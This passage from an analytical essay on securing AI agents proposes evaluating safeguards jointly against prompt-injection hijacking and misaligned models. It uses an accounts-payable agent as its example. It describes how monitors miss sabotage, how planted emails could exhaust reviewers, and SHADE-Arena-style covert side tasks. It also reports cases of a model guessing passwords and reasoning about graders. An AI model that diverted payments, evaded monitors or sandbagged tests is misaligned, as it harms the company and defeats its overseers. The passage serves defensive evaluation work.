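| Outside communication and the power to change things | The agent can't send data out or act on the instruction | The same, unless a person acts on what it writes |

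Suppose the company also has a payroll agent that reads only internal records and pays salaries. It never sees untrusted content, so the Rule of Two lets it work unsupervised. But if it is misaligned, it can send everyone's salary to the wrong account. To cover misalignment as well, the rule would have to allow an unsupervised agent either sensitive access or the power to act on the outside world, but not both.

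Leaking data is a little harder for a misaligned model than this makes it sound, because it has to find a recipient itself or publish the data openly, whereas a hijacked model gets an address from the outsider's email. Sabotage is easier, because a model that can delete the supplier records doesn't need to communicate with anyone.

Meta wrote its rule to defend against prompt injection, and it is reasonable for that purpose. The danger is that a company might move its most sensitive work to agents that read only trusted text, then supervise them less because they comply with the rule.

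### What tight limits cost

The stricter rule would stop the payroll agent from working without supervision, and tight limits meant to stop injection can be just as disruptive. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample policies forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. Under that policy, the accounts agent couldn't pay the £18,400 invoice, because the amount comes from an email. The company would have to use the amount on the purchase order and pass any mismatch to a clerk.

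Dongol's strongest general result would be even harder to use in practice. It guarantees relative security if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, the system permanently removes every tool that an injected instruction could use. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets. Under this rule, an accounts agent would lose its payment tool when it opened its first invoice. Dongol acknowledges that a system that refuses every tool call would also pass the test.

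How a system tracks data greatly affects how many tasks its agents can complete. In tests on AgentDojo, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that agents completed 62.5 percent of tasks under a policy based on the origin of data, but only 33.2 percent under a policy taken from a system called FIDES. FIDES keeps a combined label for everything the planner has read, so one untrusted email can restrict what the agent does with everything else. When the only safeguard was limiting agents to tools that seemed relevant to the request, they completed 83.7 percent of tasks. That safeguard wouldn't protect the accounts agent much, because the payment tool is always relevant.

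These defences may hinder real work more than the benchmarks suggest. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that most benchmark tasks are fully specified in the user's request, which favours defences that keep outside information away from the planner. If the clerk asks the agent to resolve the paper supplier's complaint, CaMeL's planner has to write a program before anyone has read the complaint. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes newer designs that look for another permitted way to finish a task when a policy blocks it. One of them, Prudentia, separates permission to trust a piece of data from approval of an action.

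For routine invoices, the tight limits still look worthwhile. Handling £18,400 safely justifies nearly three minutes and 127,000 input tokens, and the company can write and test one program that covers most payments. Allowing payments only to accounts on file means a clerk has to make a phone call when a supplier changes banks. If the agent's job is to investigate complaints or write software, nobody can list the permitted actions so precisely, so the company has to allow a wider range and rely more on monitors and reviewers to catch the harmful ones.

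## Testing both threats in one evaluation

A company would struggle to choose among these safeguards from the published results, because researchers have tested most of them against only one adversary, and each team used its own tasks. CaMeL stopped every planted instruction in tests with an honest planner. The monitor in SLEIGHT-Bench missed half of the attacks in tests with a hostile agent and no outsider. Neither result shows how well the safeguard would work against the other threat. To find out, someone has to test each safeguard against both adversaries, with the accounts agent processing the same invoices and nothing else changed.

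### Four conditions

The test uses either a benign model or a stand-in for a misaligned one, with inputs that are either clean or contain planted text.

| | Clean inputs | Inputs with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Benign model | **Baseline:** ordinary mistakes, utility and false positives | **Hijacking:** how often an outsider's text leads to harm |
| Misaligned stand-in | **Misalignment:** how often the model's own aim leads to harm | **Both at once:** whether one threat helps the other past the safeguards |

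The stand-in is a model that the testers have instructed or trained to pursue a harmful aim, such as diverting payments without anyone noticing.

The tasks, permissions, safeguards and review budget stay the same for both threats. The company has to pick one threshold for its monitor and accept the false alarms that result, so if the testers tuned the threshold separately for each threat, their results would describe a monitor that nobody could run. Similarly, reviewers who can check 100 actions a day have to divide those 100 reviews between the two threats.

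If the stand-in for a misaligned model follows a secret instruction, the monitor mustn't see that instruction, because a real misaligned model's plan wouldn't be written in its input. But AttriGuard has to keep the instruction when it reruns the agent. Without it, the rerun agent would be honest and wouldn't attempt the theft, so AttriGuard would seem to stop misaligned agents when it can't.

The testers should also wipe the agent's memory between runs, because otherwise a false note from a hijacking run could steer the agent in the baseline run. A separate version of the test could keep the memory to study slow attacks, or add more agents to see whether one steers another.

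One reason to test both threats at once is that they could interact. A reviewer who finds a planted email might blame the outsider who sent it for something a misaligned agent did. Many crude planted emails could also use up the day's reviews while the agent steals elsewhere. Or the emails could make the agent easier to catch, if an alarm about one leads someone to look at the agent more closely.

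Let h be the share of tasks that end in harm in the hijacking condition, and m the share in the misalignment condition. If the threats act independently and the baseline harm is negligible, the share with both at once should be about

1 − (1 − h)(1 − m).

A clearly higher result would mean that the threats help each other past the safeguards.

### Harm is only one of the results

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. The users' instructions were harmless, but the agent could break important limits in its environment while following them. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 62.2 percent of tasks safely and 37.8 percent unsafely. These figures add up to 100 percent, so the agent would apparently have received a perfect score on a test that checked only whether it finished.

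The best guardrail cut unsafe completions by about an eighth, to 33.3 percent, and left safe completions unchanged. This is a poor result, but a clear one because the researchers reported both figures. The same guardrail had classified 79.9 percent of actions correctly in a test on 324 separate examples, and that score alone would have led readers to expect a much larger reduction.

A safeguard can also reduce harm by preventing the agent from doing its job. In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks where the agent must act on what it finds along the way. None combined strong protection, clear explanations, high utility and low delay. Some defences that strictly limited actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

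For the accounts agent, the baseline should include legitimate cases that look suspicious, such as a supplier that has changed banks. A monitor may have few false positives on routine invoices and still delay every one of these. In the hijacking condition, testers should record whether the agent still pays the genuine invoice, because a filter that discards the whole email prevents the theft but also leaves the supplier unpaid.

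The evaluation should also record how often the agent causes harm without an attack. If it pays the wrong account in 1 percent of tasks with clean mail and 3 percent of tasks with planted text, the attack accounts for about 2 of those 3 percentage points.

### How an average can mislead

The figures in this table are invented. Suppose the company tests an email filter, a payment monitor and the two together, with 1,000 tasks in each condition. Harm means money going to the wrong account, and baseline harm is close to zero.

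| Invented results | No safeguard | Email filter | Payment monitor | Filter and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, baseline | 90% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| Honest payments held up, baseline | 0% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Harm, hijacking | 40% | 2% | 20% | 1% |
| Harm, misalignment | 40% | 40% | 22% | 22% |
| Average of the two | 40% | 21% | 21% | 11.5% |
| Worse of the two | 40% | 40% | 22% | 22% |
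| Harm, both threats at once | 64% | 41% | 45% | 23% |

The filter and the monitor have the same average, 21 percent, but a misaligned agent steals just as often with the filter as without it. The worst-case figure makes this obvious. If the company looked only at the average, it would probably buy the filter, because it holds up fewer honest payments.

A worst-case figure isn't enough on its own, though, because it leaves out the lower of the two harm rates. A safeguard with 2 percent harm from hijacking and 23 percent from misalignment would score slightly worse than the monitor, which has 20 and 22 percent, but most companies would still prefer that safeguard to the monitor. They need the separate figures to see that, and to see that the filter and the monitor complement each other.

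In the bottom row, the monitor alone faces both threats and allows harm in an invented 45 percent of tasks, compared with about 38 percent if the threats were independent. Perhaps the planted emails set off so many alarms that reviewers had less time for the agent's own thefts. With the filter added, the result is 23 percent, as the formula predicts, because few planted instructions get far enough to set off an alarm.

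A company could use a much smaller test to detect a failure as large as the filter's. With 50 tasks in each condition, it would expect about one theft from hijacking and 20 from misalignment. But even 1,000 tasks wouldn't be enough to distinguish the monitor's 20 percent from its 22 percent.

Real test results can also look better or worse depending on how they are summarized. In Anthropic's coding tests, prompt injection probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions, reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Mythos 5 from 0.45 to 0.41 percent. But the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both differences may be due to chance, but a reader who saw only one of them would think the result was clearer than it was.

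### Benchmarks that come close

OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark, tested deliberate misuse, prompt injection and model misbehaviour in one computer environment. Sorting tasks into these categories can show which kinds of harm an agent is prone to. To test whether a safeguard against one threat also works against another, an evaluation has to include the same task with each adversary.

A later benchmark, *OS-Blind*, described in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), uses only harmless user instructions. In some tasks the danger is in the environment, such as a phishing site the user unknowingly sends the agent to. In others the agent causes the harm itself, for example by forwarding a document that contains confidential passwords. This second kind of task involves no attacker, but the agent is being careless rather than trying to get past a monitor.

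OS-Blind runs on OSWorld, a simulated Ubuntu desktop where each task has one file that specifies its instruction, starting state and scoring. This would suit the four-condition test because a tester could copy a task, add planted text to the starting state and leave the rest unchanged.

*AgentHazard* (2026) focuses on harm that builds up through individually acceptable-looking steps. Attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder running inside Claude Code succeeded 73.63 percent of the time. A misaligned agent might also cause harm in small steps, so a joint test should score the whole run as well as each action. The Oxford monitoring benchmark ran the same monitors against two threats, but neither was a misaligned model.

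Most other benchmarks cover one risk each. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists a primary risk for every benchmark it compares, such as memory backdoors, covert sabotage or unsafe tool use. The benchmarks also use different measures, such as how often a trigger works, an AUC or a safety score, so their results can't be used to fairly compare how one safeguard performs across threats.

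*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) covers malicious users, malicious tools and failures of the agent itself in a single classification of risk sources. Yet it reports results on AgentDojo and AgentDyn separately, because merging them "would hide distinct failure modes". Both benchmarks test prompt injection, so the case for separating results on two different threats, hijacking and misalignment, is even stronger.

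### The US government's request for information

In January 2026, CAISI asked developers, companies and security researchers how to secure AI agents, with responses due by March 9. In its request, CAISI treats injection, backdoors and misaligned but uncompromised models as security risks.

CAISI describes the risk from an uncompromised model as possible damage to confidentiality, availability or integrity. Security engineers already use these terms for attacks by outsiders. An accounts agent that leaks the price list breaches confidentiality, and one that alters the supplier records damages their integrity, whoever wanted it done. A joint test could therefore use one definition of harm in all four conditions. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, adds in its announcement that models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs", and the misalignment condition tests for this.

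Backdoors are harder to classify because they need a trigger in the input but no instruction. The tester could add a backdoored stand-in and run it with and without the trigger. Chu found no benchmark in the surveyed papers for attacks that stay inactive until a trigger appears.

The request has questions about safeguards in the model, in the software around it and in human oversight, without dividing them by threat. It also has questions about how to assess the security of a particular agent system, but none about whether one test could cover both injection and misaligned objectives. It therefore classifies the two risks together but doesn't yet provide a method for measuring them.

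Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats, that these threats are holding back adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than create a new one. Testing both threats together would fit that approach, because a company that already tests its agent for prompt injection could keep the same setup and add a stand-in for a misaligned model.

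The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, warned in its response of a "synthetic insider threat", in which an agent with legitimate access gathers data, credentials and influence using only permitted actions. This threat is hypothetical, but it matters for the design of the evaluation because a stand-in has no chance to behave this way if every test task ends after one payment.

### What system cards test

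Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 covers both threats in detail, but in separate chapters and with different safeguards. In the prompt injection tests, the agent is the ordinary model and an outsider attacks it. The safeguards are the probes, plus Auto Mode in the browser tests.

The alignment chapter mostly examines the model without the safeguards around it, which Anthropic says are not its focus there. Two tests at the end of the chapter, in which testers instruct the model to misbehave, come closest to the misalignment condition.

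SHADE-Arena gives an agent a long ordinary task, a harmful side task, and instructions to complete both without looking suspicious to a monitor. Opus 5 succeeded in about 4 to 5 percent of runs when the monitor could read the model's reasoning. The test had only 24 tasks, and most of the successes came from a few of them. A second test uses LinuxArena, a set of software environments built by Redwood Research and EquiStamp. Opus 5 completed the harmful task there more often than other recent Opus models, but a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6 caught nearly every attempt, so fewer than 1 percent of runs succeeded unnoticed.

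A company can't compare these figures with the browser tests, where no attack got past Auto Mode, because the tasks and monitors differ. The LinuxArena monitor reads the agent's reasoning, which Auto Mode never receives. Readers of the card can't tell how often Auto Mode would catch the SHADE-Arena sabotage, or how well the LinuxArena monitor would handle planted text.

OpenAI divides its results in a similar way. Its system card for GPT-5.6 covers prompt injection under robustness, next to jailbreaks, and misaligned behaviour in a later chapter on alignment. In that chapter, the company forecasts misbehaviour by simulating ChatGPT and internal traffic. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports findings on prompt injection separately from those on monitoring the model's reasoning. The November card for Mythos 5.2 also has a separate section on prompt injection, according to Mowshowitz's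 outline.

Separate chapters make sense for a developer that wants to know what its model is like, but they are less useful for finding safeguards that interact. The Opus 5 card contains a possible example of such an interaction. When certain safety classifiers flag a request to Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 takes over. Anthropic found the combination slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone, but believes the combination is still safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

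Opus 4.8 is also easier to hijack. In the coding tests without extra safeguards, 7.03 percent of attempts succeeded against it, compared with 0.56 percent for Opus 5. The attacking program had trained on earlier models, which may exaggerate the gap. Even so, a classifier meant to prevent misuse could make an agent more vulnerable to planted text whenever it hands the work to a model that is easier to hijack. Testing both threats together would have a good chance of revealing this.

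### Objections to a joint test

**Stand-ins may not behave like misaligned models.** A model told to steal may be much clumsier, or much more determined, than one whose training left it with a hidden aim. Nobody has a confirmed example of a model with such an aim to compare it with. The misbehaviour that Anthropic caught in its own use of Opus 5 looked quite different from theft, because the model was trying to finish the user's task. For example, an early version guessed common passwords after a service accidentally logged it out.

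Testers can reduce the problem by using several stand-ins, including one instructed to misbehave, one trained to misbehave and one that is merely overeager. If the payment monitor does better than the email filter against all of them, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the details of any one. The exact rate is much less trustworthy, because a result of 22 percent describes those stand-ins and may not match what the company's own model would do.

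**Models may recognise the test.** A benign model that suspects a test could handle its mail more carefully, and a model standing in for a misaligned one could try less hard, so comparing hijacking results with misalignment results is risky. Comparing two safeguards within one condition is safer because the same model sees the same tasks, although a safeguard that visibly interrupts the work could itself reveal the test.

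Testers can look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. Anthropic checked for this in 850 transcripts from tests of Opus 5's dangerous capabilities. An automated grader found something at least slightly odd in 18 of them. In 16 of those, the model had found a way to get a higher score but declined to use it because that would have been cheating. Anthropic saw nothing that would have changed the results. The boundary between tests and real use is also less clear than the objection requires. In one case from Anthropic's internal monitoring, analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it was thinking about how a grader would see its actions, although it wasn't in training.

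**The two red teams differ in skill and effort.** Hundreds of people competing for prize money might write the planted emails, while the model standing in for a misaligned one gets a paragraph of instructions and one try. If hijacking then causes more harm in the test, the company has learned mainly that one team tried harder. Giving both teams the same hours wouldn't fix this, because writing a persuasive email and planning a theft that goes unnoticed are different skills.

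Shared attacks help a little, because they let different companies test their models against attacks of the same quality. Dziemian and colleagues chose up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario in the Gray Swan competition. They released the testing software and kept most of the attack texts private, but they offer to run the full set on request. Fixed attacks soon become too easy, however. Of the 37 attack papers in Wang and colleagues' survey, 14 describe programs that search for effective text, while most evaluations of defences still use handwritten templates.

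A better evaluation would show how harm rises with effort. For hijacking, testers could report the attack success rate after one attempt and after 200. For misalignment, they could report how much the model standing in for a misaligned one steals before the monitor first catches it. The measures should differ because the two adversaries don't get the same number of chances.

**Nobody knows how common each threat is.** This is a strong objection to a single joint score, because an average assumes an answer. In the invented example, suppose that 1 percent of tasks include a planted email and that the company sees a 1 percent chance that its model is misaligned. Counting each threat separately, the expected share of tasks with harm is

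0.01 × 2% + 0.01 × 40% = 0.0042, or 0.42 percent,

with the filter. With the monitor it is also 0.42 percent. If the company raises its estimate of misalignment to 3 percent, the figures become 1.22 percent with the filter and 0.86 percent with the monitor, so the monitor is now the better choice.

Such estimates change. By the time it deployed Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It cited greater uncertainty after recent incident disclosures, which it had discussed in its August 2026 Risk Report. A company can quickly redo its calculation after such a change only if it kept separate results for each threat rather than just the average.

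Two threats with equal expected losses can still pose very different risks. Planted emails would cause occasional thefts throughout the year. Misalignment would most likely cause none, but if the agent did turn out to be misaligned, it would divert money in 40 percent of its tasks until someone noticed. A company that couldn't survive a month of those thefts has good reason to give the misalignment result more weight than the 1 percent estimate suggests.
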